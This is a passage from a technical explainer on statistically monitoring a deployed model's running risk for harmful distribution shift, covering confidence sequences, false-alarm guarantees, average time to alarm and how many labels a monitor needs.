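If the mean changes, the bound can fail, because varying stakes give some cases more weight than others. Suppose a model makes no errors in its first 500 cases and then gets 40% of the next 500 wrong. Its running risk, the average risk since monitoring began, climbs to 20% by the end. A gambler stakes nothing on the first 500 cases and 1 on each case after that. In the game with m = 20%, this gambler typically reaches a wealth of 40 after about 36 cases of the bad period. That wealth is enough to rule out a risk of 20% or less, although the running risk is still below 3%.

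A constant stake avoids this problem. Let R_i be the true risk at step i. The gambler's expected factor at that step is 1 + λ(R_i − m), and dividing the actual factor by it gives a fair game. The product of these expected factors up to time t is at most exp(λt(R̄_t − m)), where R̄_t is the running risk. As long as the running risk is no more than m, that product is at most 1, so the gambler's wealth is no more than the wealth in the fair game. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the fair game's wealth ever reaches a given level, and the same bound therefore applies to the gambler's wealth while the running risk stays at or below m.

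The gambler's wealth is then an *e-process*, a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and, under every distribution the null hypothesis allows, stays at or below some test supermartingale. An e-process needn't be a supermartingale itself. In the example, the expected wealth rises from step to step in the bad period, but the earlier losses in the good period outweigh these gains.

The drawback of a single constant stake is that it suits only one size of gap between m and the true risk, so the resulting bound never closes in on the truth. Howard and colleagues solve this by averaging over many constant stakes, with weights chosen in advance. For each λ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, they use the process

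exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

S_t is the sum of the differences between each loss and its true risk. V_t is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and a prediction of it from earlier data, such as the average loss so far. This process is a supermartingale however the risks change, and so is a weighted average of such processes. By Ville's inequality, the average will probably never reach 1/δ. The monitor works out the largest S_t that would keep it below 1/δ, calls that value u(V_t), and gets the lower bound

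L_t = (average loss so far) − u(V_t)/t.

This is the *conjugate-mixture empirical Bernstein bound*. It is called "empirical" because it estimates the variability of the losses from the data. "Conjugate mixture" refers to a choice of weights that makes the average easy to calculate.

The bound that allows for drift is hardly looser than the betting bound once there are enough data. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two on a stream with a constant risk, where both are valid, and the betting bound was tighter only when there were few cases.

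Betting with varying stakes does work under drift if the null hypothesis is the stricter claim that the risk is below the threshold at every step, because the gambler then can't gain on average at any step. Cao notes that Timans and colleagues use betting to test a claim about the risk at each step, and their approach belongs with methods that monitor current risk.

### Supervised risk monitoring, step by step

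Podkopaev and Ramdas combined these tools in 2021. Their method, supervised risk monitoring, tests two hypotheses about the running risk:

- H₀ (no harmful shift): R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol at every time t.
- H₁ (harmful shift): R̄_t > R_S + ε_tol at some time t.

R_S is the source risk and ε_tol is the tolerance. The operator chooses two error allowances, δ_S for the source data and δ_T for the deployment data, which are usually equal.

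1. Before deployment, calculate the upper bound U_S on the source risk and add the tolerance to get the rejection threshold.
2. When the true label of a case arrives, calculate the loss on that case.
3. Update the lower bound L_t on the running risk, using a confidence sequence that has at most a probability δ_T of ever being too high.
4. Raise the alarm if L_t > U_S + ε_tol. Otherwise, wait for the next label.

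Suppose that the model made 10% errors on 1,000 source cases, the tolerance is 5 points, and each allowance is 2.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality the source margin is 4.3 points, so the rejection threshold is 19.3%. For the deployment data, Howard and colleagues give a formula that can be worked out by hand:

margin = [1.7 √(V(ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13] / t,

where V is V_t, or 1 if V_t is smaller. If the model gets 30% of cases wrong from the first day, V_t is about 0.21t, and the monitor's calculations look like this:

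| Labelled cases | Observed error | Margin | Lower bound | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 35 points | 0% | no |
| 300 | 30% | 17 points | 13% | no |
| 600 | 30% | 10.6 points | 19.4% | yes |

The observed error rate is far above the threshold throughout, but the monitor raises an alarm only once chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Solving for u(V_t) numerically may give a tighter margin and an earlier alarm.

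Labels often arrive in batches. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, each time step brings one batch, and the monitor treats the batch's average loss as a single observation. Every time step has equal weight in the running risk, so a day with 10 labelled cases counts as much as a day with 1,000. If the days with few cases are also unusual, the running risk can differ noticeably from the model's average risk per case.

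### Why false alarms are rare

The proof of the false-alarm guarantee needs only the two bounds and the union bound. Suppose that no harmful shift occurs and that both bounds are correct, which means that U_S is at least the source risk and L_t is never above the running risk. Then at every time t

L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol.

The lower bound never exceeds the rejection threshold, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong. The source bound is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and the deployment bound is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T. By the union bound,

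P(the monitor ever raises a false alarm) ≤ δ_S + δ_T.

If each of the two possible failures has a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor. The union bound is only slightly loose here because it adds the probabilities of two failures, instead of one for every check.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or what kind of shift occurs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that keep updating themselves during deployment. The monitor scores each case with the version of the model in use at the time and compares the running risk across these versions with the source risk of the original model. But the guarantee rests on three assumptions.

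*The loss has known limits.* The bounds above use losses between 0 and 1, and a loss with other fixed limits can be rescaled.

*The cases are independent.* Ten scans of one patient contain less information than scans of ten patients. The bound of Howard and colleagues can handle some dependence, but it then limits the average of each case's expected loss given the earlier cases. That average can differ from the running risk in the hypotheses.

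*The labels are correct and the labelled cases are representative.* If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients who come back with complaints, the measured average loss will be too high and may cause an alarm even though the model hasn't got worse. Delayed labels are less serious because they postpone the alarm without making a false one more likely, as long as the delay doesn't affect which cases get labelled.

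The guarantee covers only false alarms, but the monitor will also detect a shift that is large enough and lasts. This is because the margin around the observed average shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. If the running risk settles above the rejection threshold, the monitor will eventually raise the alarm with probability 1, although how long that takes is a separate question.

### The original experiments

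Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on the label shift described earlier, in which two classes overlap and class 1 makes up 25% of the source data. They used 1,000 source cases and a tolerance of 5 points. They varied the share of class 1 in deployment across 20 values between 10% and 90%, and ran the monitor 250 times at each value. Each run used up to 2,000 deployment cases, in batches of 50. The risk was constant within each run, so they could compare the betting bound with a Hoeffding bound and an empirical Bernstein bound.

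The bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts more often than the Hoeffding bound did. The betting bound performed best and needed the fewest cases. The pattern was similar when the Brier score replaced the error rate and the test was for a 10% relative increase.

The monitor in this simulation could not detect every harmful shift, because the source margin puts the rejection threshold at around 20% error. A shift is harmful once class 1 makes up about 44% of the data, but by this classifier's error formula, the risk passes the threshold only when class 1 reaches about 53%.

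In the experiment with handwritten digits, the monitor received clean or distorted images in batches of 50, with 50 runs for each condition. Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained five networks in the same way and tested each on 25 random orderings of the images, to check that the harm from moving the digits wasn't specific to one network. Moving the digits was consistently harmful to all five.

The fog experiment used a larger network that classified about 80% of clean photographs correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas set aside 1,000 photographs to tune the size of its answer sets and another 1,000 to bound its source risk. They repeated the experiment with sets meant to miss the right answer at most 5% of the time instead of 10%. The sets became larger and the fog did less harm, but the thickest fog still consistently set off the alarm.

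Another experiment used a covariate shift that exposes a bad choice of model. The task was to distinguish a cluster at the centre of a circle from a band around its edge. The source data contained only a third of the band, on one side, so a straight line separated it well from the centre. In deployment the band went all the way round, and no straight line could separate the two. Even with only 100 cases to bound the source risk and a tolerance of 10 points, the monitor detected the shift after only a small number of cases.

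All these shifts were present from the first deployment case, which makes them easier to detect because no earlier period of good performance holds the running risk down. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a gradual drift, which is harder to detect. The share of class 1 started at 25% and rose by 10 points every 200 cases until it reached 85%. Only the conjugate-mixture bound was valid in this simulation, and the monitor using it consistently detected the harm. But the running risk responds slowly to drift. According to the error formula, the model's current risk passes the risk threshold after 400 cases, while its running risk passes it only after about 950.

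## What does average time to alarm measure, and why compare monitors by it?

The false-alarm guarantee puts no limit on how long a monitor may take to detect a harmful shift. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly. A comparison of monitors therefore also needs a measure of speed, and Zhang and colleagues use the *average time to alarm*:

T = E[ min{ t ≥ 1 : the monitor raises an alarm at step t } ].

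The expectation is over the random data that one harmful scenario can produce. A harmful scenario is a fixed sequence of distributions whose running risk exceeds the risk threshold at some point. To estimate T, a researcher simulates the scenario many times, records the step of the first alarm in each run and averages these steps.

There are infinitely many harmful scenarios, so no monitor has a single average time to alarm. The same monitor might take 30 days if the error rate jumps to 50% and 300 days if it rises gradually to 20%. The average also depends on how many labels arrive at each time step. Zhang and colleagues usually give the monitor one true label per step, so 500 steps mean 500 labelled cases. With batches of 50 labels, 500 steps would mean 25,000 cases.

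### Where the clock starts

This definition counts time from the start of monitoring. It could also count from when the shift happens or when the running risk passes the risk threshold, and these choices give very different numbers.

Suppose that a model gets 10% of cases wrong for the first 60 days of monitoring and 25% from then on, with the same number of cases every day. The risk threshold is 15%. After t days (for t above 60), the running risk is

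[60 × 10% + (t − 60) × 25%] / t,

which reaches 15% on day 90. Suppose also that the first alarm comes on day 130 on average.

| The clock starts at | Day | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| the start of monitoring | 0 | 130 days |
| the shift | 60 | 70 days |
| the running risk reaching the threshold | 90 | 40 days |

The average time to alarm is 130 days. The model has been making extra errors since day 60, so the average detection delay is 70 days, which is the figure that matters to the people affected. For the first 30 of those days, the running risk was still acceptable, so a monitor of running risk had nothing to detect yet. The monitor needed the other 40 days to gather enough evidence.

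The starting point for measuring time to alarm doesn't affect the difference in steps between two monitors in the same scenario, but it does affect the percentage difference. In one test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answers questions, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The true risk passed the threshold at step 280. Supervised risk monitoring raised the alarm at around step 530. Their own method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, which adds machine-made labels to the true ones, raised it at around step 500. That is about 30 steps earlier, or 6% of supervised risk monitoring's time to alarm when measured from the start of monitoring, 9% when measured from the shift and 12% when measured from the point where the risk passed the threshold.

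A gradual shift may not have a clear starting point. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two methods on images that they made increasingly noisy. The risk passed the threshold at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, and the other method did so at around step 800. The new method's time to alarm is about 5% shorter if measured from the start of monitoring and about 20% shorter if measured from step 600.

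### Older measures of speed

Statisticians have studied the speed of change detectors since the 1950s. To write their measures in one notation, let τ be the step of the first alarm and ν the last step before the change. If ν = 0, the change is present from the start, and if ν = ∞, it never happens. E_ν is the expectation when the change comes right after step ν.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the first two measures to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The first is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes, now usually called the *average run length*. The second is the average time to detection when the change is present from the start, which is the average time to alarm in that particular scenario. Some authors call both measures average run lengths.

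A simple detector that raises the alarm as soon as a model makes two errors in a row shows how these measures relate to later ones. At a constant error rate p, it raises the alarm after (1 + p)/p² cases on average. In the table, the error rate is 10% before the change and 50% after it.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Two-error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run length | E_∞[τ] | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes | 110 cases |
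| Page's time to detection | E₀[τ] | Average time to alarm if the change is present from the start | 6 cases |
| Conditional average delay | E_ν[τ − ν, given τ > ν] | Average delay after a change at a stated time, leaving out runs with an earlier alarm | 6 cases if ν = 0, about 5.8 if later |
| Pollak's delay | largest value of E_ν[τ − ν, given τ > ν] over all ν | Conditional average delay for the worst possible time of change | 6 cases |
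| Lorden's delay | largest value of E_ν[max(τ − ν, 0), given the data up to ν] over all ν and all possible earlier data | Average delay for the worst time of change and the least helpful data before it | 6 cases |

The conditional average delay leaves out early alarms because they would make a monitor look faster than it is. Suppose that, in the 60-day example, 5% of runs raise a false alarm on day 20 and the rest still raise the alarm on day 130 on average. The average time to alarm falls to 124.5 days, although the monitor is no better at detecting the shift.

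If the change is present from the start, no alarm can come before it, so the average time to alarm, Page's time to detection and the conditional average delay are equal. If the risk is also above the threshold from the first step, it doesn't matter which of the three starting points a researcher counts from.

Pollak's and Lorden's delays equal that number only if the start is the worst time for a change. This is true of the two-error detector, because a later change sometimes comes right after an error, and then one more error sets off the alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that Pollak's delay is never larger than Lorden's. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes Lorden's delay as pessimistic because it assumes the worst data before the change. For a monitor of average loss, the worst data would be a long run of perfect predictions.

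Neither worst case is useful for ranking monitors of running risk. In the example above, 60 good days delayed the threshold crossing by 30 days, and 600 would delay it by 300. The good period can be any length, so the worst-case delay is infinite for every such monitor. The average delay in a stated scenario can still differ between monitors.

The ranking can also depend on the scenario when the worst case is finite. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that among detectors with a given average run length, none has the shortest delay for every time of change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) illustrates this by comparing four detectors, each tuned to an average run length of 1,000 steps, on simulated noise whose mean rises by half a standard deviation. CUSUM, which uses the strongest evidence for a change at any single past moment, had the shortest worst-case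 delay. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence over all past moments, was faster when the change came later.

Names and conventions vary between papers. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use "conditional average detection delay" for a change at a fixed time, while Halme and Koivunen use the same term for Pollak's worst case. Halme and Koivunen also define ν as the first step after the change instead of the last step before it, which can make the delay for the same alarm one step shorter.

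### Turning time into harm

The best reason to measure time is that it converts easily into harm. If the error rate rises by a constant amount,

extra errors = cases per day × rise in error rate × days from shift to alarm.

At 1,000 cases a day and a rise of 7 percentage points, a ten-day delay means 1,000 × 0.07 × 10 = 700 extra errors. If each error costs $20, as in the retraining example earlier, the delay costs $14,000. When the rise varies from day to day, the operator can add up each day's extra errors.

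This is also a good reason to use the average instead of the median. Suppose one monitor always takes 20 days to detect this shift, while another takes 10 days in nine runs out of ten and 150 days in the tenth. The second has half the median delay, but its average delay is 24 days, so it allows 1,680 extra errors on average, compared with 1,400 for the first.

The extra errors continue after the alarm until someone fixes or replaces the model. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that detect drift and choose a response. Besides detection delay, it measures recovery time and the number of steps the system spends above the risk threshold. The number of steps is closer to the total harm, but it depends on the quality of the response as well as on the monitor.

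Average delay is a less reliable way to compare monitors when harm isn't proportional to time. Halme and Koivunen give the examples of financial losses that compound and faults that spread through a power grid. They describe a penalty of (β^d − 1)/(β − 1) for a delay of d steps, which grows faster with each step if β is above 1. With β = 1.1 and one-day steps, a monitor that always takes 15 days to raise an alarm has a penalty of 31.8. One that takes 10 or 20 days with equal probability has the same average delay, but its average penalty is 36.6, about 15% higher.

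### Detecting the shift eventually is not enough

Power can't distinguish between monitors that are all certain to detect a shift eventually. If one monitor takes 20 days on average to raise an alarm and another takes 200, both have a power of 100% in the long run. But if the shift causes 70 extra errors a day, an average of 1,400 occur before the first monitor's alarm and 14,000 before the second's.

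A researcher could instead set a deadline and compare the probability of an alarm by then. Podkopaev and Ramdas did something similar when they counted how often different bounds led to an alarm within 2,000 cases. But the result depends on the deadline. With a deadline of 10 days, both of these monitors would probably look useless, and with one of several years they would look equally good.

The average time to alarm doesn't require a deadline, because it takes all of them into account:

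E[τ] = P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) + …

The average time to alarm is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the monitor has not raised an alarm by that step. Each term is the probability of missing the shift if that step were the deadline. An operator with a real deadline, such as a monthly safety review, would still benefit from checking the probability for that date.

### Speed means little without equal false-alarm control

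A monitor that always raises the alarm at the first step has an average time to alarm of 1 in every scenario. This is the lowest possible value, but the monitor is useless because it raises the alarm whether or not there is a harmful shift. Comparing monitors by speed therefore makes sense only when they have the same limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set this limit to 25% by default for the methods they compare.

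If the two-error detector waits for three errors in a row instead of two, its average run length rises from 110 cases to 1,110, and its average time to detect a change that is present from the start rises from 6 cases to 14. The three-error version is slower but has far fewer false alarms, so detection times alone can't show which version is better.

More efficient detectors can achieve the same increase in average run length with less added delay. Halme and Koivunen explain that the delay of the best detectors grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so each tenfold increase in run length adds about the same number of steps. By their formula, a tenfold increase adds about 4.5 cases of delay when the error rate changes from 10% to 50%, whereas the simple detector's delay grew by 8 cases.

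The monitors also need the same *kind* of false-alarm control. Supervised risk monitoring limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens, whereas many change detectors only guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that a monitor can't have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length, because if there is some chance that a false alarm never comes, the average wait for one is infinite.

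The average run length is useful when an operator can tolerate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor after each one. Its reciprocal is then the rate of false alarms, such as one per 110 cases. But a monitor with a long average run length can still often raise a false alarm early. For example, if a monitor on a stream without any shift raises the alarm on day 1 in half of all runs and on day 1,999 in the other half, its average run length is 1,000 days.

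Some detectors rule this out with a stronger guarantee. Saha and Ramdas, as well as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, develop detectors that guarantee an average run length of γ and a probability of at most m/γ that a false alarm comes within the first m steps. If γ is 1,000 days, the probability of a false alarm in the first 50 days is at most 5%.

A system may also be fast because it needs much less evidence to act. The controller that Lamaakal and colleagues propose hands cases over to a fallback, such as a human, when an *upper* bound on the current risk exceeds the threshold. It therefore acts unless the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, whereas supervised risk monitoring waits for evidence that the risk is too high. Suppose the threshold is 15% and a model has got its first ten labelled cases right. Even an ordinary 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 26%, so such a controller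 would use the fallback. This caution may be sensible when errors are dangerous and the fallback is cheap, but it would be unfair to compare the controller's reaction time with that of supervised risk monitoring.

### When the average is finite

If there is any chance that the alarm never comes, the average time to alarm is infinite, even if the monitor is fast in every other run. Saha and Ramdas show that this is unavoidable for a large class of change detectors.

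Suppose a monitor has to detect any change in a model's error rate. If the error rate stays constant, whatever its value, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. In this example, the error rate is 10% for the first 50 cases and 30% from then on.

1. If the error rate had been 30% from the first case, there would have been no change. On such a stream, the monitor has to stay silent forever with a probability of at least 95%.
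2. Any sequence of 50 right and wrong predictions that is possible at an error rate of 30% is also possible at 10%, although its probability is different.
3. The stream that changes from 10% to 30% can therefore look exactly like one on which the monitor stays silent forever. The probability of this may be tiny, but it isn't zero.
4. The average delay is therefore infinite, even if the average leaves out runs with an alarm before the change.

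The argument holds only if the same events are possible before and after the change, which is usually true of error rates. It would not apply to a model that could never make an error before the change.

Researchers have to describe the speed of such detectors in another way. Saha and Ramdas calculate a number of steps within which the alarm will come with high probability. In one of their simulations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas stop each run at a fixed limit after the change, record that limit as the delay if no alarm has come, and report the median delay.

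A risk threshold avoids the problem because no distribution counts as both acceptable and harmful. If the threshold is 15%, for example, a constant error rate of 30% is harmful, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require the monitor to stay silent. Shin and colleagues use a similar division in a basketball example. They wanted to detect when the Cleveland Cavaliers had improved, as measured by their score minus their opponents' in each game. An average of −1 or less counted as the old level of performance, and an average above 1 counted as a real improvement. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

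Separating acceptable from harmful distributions makes a finite average time to alarm possible but doesn't guarantee it. For supervised risk monitoring, the average is finite if the error rate is constant and above the rejection threshold, because the probability that the monitor hasn't yet raised an alarm shrinks exponentially as cases accumulate. But a harmful shift can leave the error rate below the rejection threshold, as with the lasting 17% in the earlier example. The monitor will probably never raise an alarm for such a shift, so the average time to alarm is infinite.

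Even for a large shift, the average is finite only with the source sample held fixed. Suppose the true source error is 10%, the developers test 1,000 cases, and the error rate later rises to 30%. The source sample could by chance contain so many errors that the rejection threshold is above 30%. The probability of this is far below one in a billion, but it makes the average over all possible source samples infinite. A simulation will practically never produce such a sample, so its estimate describes the monitor's speed with ordinary source samples.

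## What determines how long a monitor needs?

The time to alarm is easiest to analyse when the shift is present from the start, every case has a correct label, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The losses then behave like flips of a biased coin, with a probability p of an error. This p is the true risk, and the time to alarm is the number of labels the monitor needs to establish that p is above the threshold θ.

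Zhang and colleagues analyse an example with a true risk of 50% and a threshold of 42%. They usually allow a 20% chance of a false alarm from the deployment data, so δ is 0.2 in the calculations below unless stated otherwise. The first calculations assume the threshold is known.

### The fewest labels any monitor can need

Each label provides a little evidence. An error is 0.5/0.42 = 1.19 times as likely at a risk of 50% as at a risk of 42%, and a correct answer is 0.5/0.58 = 0.86 times as likely. The product of these factors over all cases so far is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the data fit a risk of 50% than one of 42%. If the true risk is 50%, half the labels reveal errors on average, so the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.01297 per label.

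This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two risks. For 0-or-1 losses it is

KL(p, θ) = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

It is zero if p equals θ and grows as they move apart. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that if a monitor has a false-alarm probability of at most δ and is certain to detect the shift eventually, its average time to alarm is at least

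ln(1/δ) / KL(p, θ).

In the example, this is 1.609 / 0.01297, or about 124 labels.

This follows from comparing the same monitor on two streams, one with a risk of 50% and one with a risk of exactly 42%. It has to raise the alarm on the first stream with probability 1 and on the second with a probability of at most 20%. The divergence between these two probabilities is at least ln(1/0.2) = 1.609. Processing data can't create new evidence, so the labels must provide at least this much. Each label provides 0.01297 on average, so any such monitor needs at least 124 labels on average.

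A monitor designed for a harmful risk of exactly 50% can come close to this limit by raising the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 5. In the betting game described earlier, this is the same as staking 0.33 on each case against a risk of 42% and waiting for the wealth to reach 5. The last error usually takes the wealth slightly past 5, by a factor of at most 1.19, so the average time is between 124 and 138 labels.

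### What a confidence sequence needs

Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate alarm time for supervised risk monitoring from a simple version of the monitor's lower bound, with one constant λ instead of an average over many. S_t, V_t and ψ(λ) mean the same as in the conjugate-mixture bound.

1. For any fixed λ between 0 and 1, the probability that exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality.
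2. As long as it stays below 1/δ, S_t is less than u(V_t) = ln(1/δ)/λ + ψ(λ)V_t/λ. Plotted against V_t, this limit is a straight line, so it is called a *linear boundary*.
3. The lower bound on the risk is the average loss so far minus u(V_t)/t.
4. After many cases, the average loss is close to p and V_t is close to tv, where v = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single loss. The alarm therefore comes when p − u(tv)/t exceeds θ.
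5. Let Δ = p − θ be the gap between the true risk and the threshold. Solving for t gives

t ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v).

The numerator is the same as in the lower bound. The denominator is the evidence each label provides, which is λΔ from the gap minus ψ(λ)v for noise.

The time is shortest when λ = Δ/(Δ + v), and the formula then simplifies to

t ≈ ln(1/δ) / (Δ − v ln(1 + Δ/v)).

In the example, Δ is 0.08, v is 0.25 and the best λ is about 0.24. The denominator is 0.08 − 0.25 ln 1.32 = 0.01059, so the monitor needs about 152 labels, 22% more than the lower bound. The formula is approximate, but Zhang and colleagues found alarm times close to it in simulation.

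A poor choice of λ can increase the number of labels the monitor needs. It needs about 242 labels with λ = 0.1 and about 375 with λ = 0.4. With λ = 0.45, the deduction for noise is larger than the contribution from the gap, so the monitor will probably never raise the alarm.

### The gap matters more than the false-alarm limit

The true risk is 50% in every row of the table, while either the threshold or the false-alarm limit varies. The linear boundary uses the best λ for each row.

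| Threshold | False-alarm limit δ | Lower bound | Best linear boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 20% | 124 labels | 152 labels |
| 34% | 20% | 30 | 44 |
| 46% | 20% | 501 | 556 |
| 48% | 20% | 2,010 | 2,118 |
| 42% | 10% | 178 | 217 |
| 42% | 1% | 355 | 435 |
| 42% | 0.1% | 533 | 652 |

Halving the gap from 8 to 4 points roughly quadruples the time. For small gaps, the divergence is close to Δ²/(2v), as Agrawal and colleagues prove, and the linear boundary's denominator approaches the same value. Both times are then about

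2v ln(1/δ) / Δ².

The false-alarm limit matters much less than the gap because only its logarithm enters the formula. Each time the operator halves the limit, the linear boundary needs another 65 labels. Cutting the false-alarm probability from 20% to 1% takes 283 more labels, whereas halving the gap takes 404 more. An operator who wants to avoid false alarms can often accept the extra delay from a strict limit, but should be more careful about raising the tolerance. If a shift takes the risk 8 points above the threshold, an extra 4 points of tolerance makes detection take nearly four times as long.

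### Noisy losses take longer

An error rate 8 percentage points above the allowed limit is easier to detect when errors are rare. If a model is allowed to get 2% of cases wrong but gets 10% wrong, the excess is soon obvious. With a limit of 42% and an actual rate of 50%, the excess is harder to distinguish from chance because the losses vary more.

| True risk and threshold | Variance of the loss | Lower bound | Best variance-adaptive line | Best Hoeffding line |
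|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 42% | 0.25 | 124 labels | 152 labels | 126 labels |
| 18% and 10% | 0.148 | 55 | 100 | 126 |
| 10% and 2% | 0.09 | 19 | 71 | 126 |

The last column is for a linear boundary based on Hoeffding's inequality, which always assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25. Its best alarm time is about ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²), whatever the error rate. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) proves that in a worst case, a Hoeffding-type test can't raise the alarm earlier than this. The variance is 0.25 when the true risk is 50%, so Hoeffding's line raises the alarm sooner there than the line that estimates the variance, but at lower error rates the variance-adaptive line is faster.

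At low error rates, even the variance-adaptive line is far from the lower bound, partly because its λ must stay below 1. In the betting game with a threshold of 2%, the best stake against a true risk of 10% is about 4, and the rules allow stakes of up to 50. A betting bound can therefore make better use of rare errors if the risk is constant.

Losses between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, vary less than 0-or-1 losses with the same average. For such a loss with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, the variance-adaptive line needs about 50 labels to detect that the average is above 0.42. As the variance approaches zero, the number of labels falls towards ln(1/δ)/Δ, which is 20 here, so halving the gap Δ then only doubles the time.

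Averaging labels in batches also reduces the variance, but it can waste labels. Suppose ten labels arrive each day and the monitor treats their average as one observation. The variance is then 0.025, and the formula gives an alarm after about 36 days, or 365 labels. A monitor that processed the same labels one at a time would need 152, or about 15 days' worth. Batching is slower because the bound allows for a daily average anywhere between 0 and 1, although an average of ten losses is rarely close to either extreme.

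### A small test set delays every alarm

In practice, the rejection threshold includes a margin for uncertainty about the source risk, which narrows the gap that the monitor has to detect.

Suppose that the source risk is 37% and the tolerance is 5 points, so the risk threshold is still 42%. The developers estimate the source risk from a test sample and use Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% chance of error. If the observed source error happens to equal the true one, a lasting rise to 50% has these alarm times with the best variance-adaptive line:

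| Labelled source cases | Source margin | Remaining gap | Labels until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7.7 points | 0.3 points | about 120,000 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1,340 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 520 |
| 4,000 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 250 |
| 16,000 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 190 |
| Source risk known exactly | 0 | 8.0 | 152 |

With 1,000 source cases, the monitor needs more than three times as many labels as it would if the source risk were known. In this one scenario, going from 500 to 1,000 source cases saves about 820 deployment labels, so the first such shift would save more labels than the 500 added to the test data. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 saves only about 60.

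How the operator splits the false-alarm allowance between the two bounds matters less. Zhang and colleagues usually give 5% to the source bound and 20% to the deployment bound. With 1,000 source cases, an even split of 12.5% each would only cut the time in this example from about 520 labels to 510.

### The price of not knowing the harmful risk

The best λ depends on how high the risk will be after the shift, which the operator doesn't know in advance. A line tuned for a gap of 8 points will probably never detect a lasting gap of less than 3.6 points. A likelihood-ratio monitor has the same weakness. If it is designed for a harmful risk of 50% but the true risk is 46%, its evidence grows so slowly that it needs about 29,000 labels, compared with about 500 for a monitor designed for 46%.

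Podkopaev and Ramdas give a similar reason for not using the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test requires the distributions under both hypotheses, and in risk monitoring both are usually unknown.

One solution, used in the conjugate-mixture bound, is to bet on many possibilities at once. Suppose a gambler divides the starting money equally among 100 different stakes and never moves money between them. The gambler then always has at least 1/100 of what they would have had by using the best stake for all the money. To make up for this factor, the monitor needs at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of extra evidence, or about 355 labels in the main example. The actual number of extra labels is smaller because stakes close to the best one also earn money.

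Another solution is to adjust the stake as the losses arrive. Durand and Wintenberger analyse such strategies by their *regret*, which is the logarithm of the wealth the best constant stake would have earned minus the logarithm of the gambler's actual wealth. A low regret means the gambler has lost little by having to learn the stake.

Deep and Agrawal (2026), in *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing*, study a test that doesn't need to know the harmful risk. For 0-or-1 losses, it raises the alarm when

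t × KL(observed error rate, θ) ≥ 1 + ln(2(1 + t)/δ).

The term ln(1 + t) is mostly the price of not knowing the harmful risk. Setting the observed error rate to 50% gives these approximate alarm times for the main example:

| False-alarm limit δ | Lower bound | Test that doesn't know the harmful risk | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 124 labels | 770 labels | about 640 |
| 1% | 355 | 1,020 | about 660 |
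| 1 in a million | 1,065 | 1,770 | about 710 |

The extra time hardly changes as the limit becomes stricter, so it shrinks relative to the lower bound. The test takes six times as long as the lower bound at a limit of 20%, but only 1.7 times as long at one in a million. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for tests of this kind, the ratio of the average alarm time to the lower bound tends to 1 as δ goes to zero. This holds for every harmful risk, even though the risk isn't known in advance. The proof covers all losses between 0 and 1 and uses the smallest divergence between the harmful loss distribution and any distribution whose mean is exactly θ.

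This result is of little help to an operator with a false-alarm limit of 5% or 20%, because the extra delay is still large at those limits. The test in the table isn't the fastest possible, partly because it also looks for risks below the threshold. The supervised monitor worked out earlier is also slower than it could be. It took about 600 cases to detect a true risk of 30%, while the lower bound for that example is 113 labels and the best-tuned line needs about 180. Much of the delay therefore comes from using a convenient formula to cover every possible size of gap, and a tighter bound could shorten it.

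Agrawal and colleagues also examine what happens when δ stays fixed and the gap shrinks towards zero. For a monitor that has to detect gaps of any size, they prove that the average time must grow at least in proportion to

(1/KL) × ln ln(1/KL),

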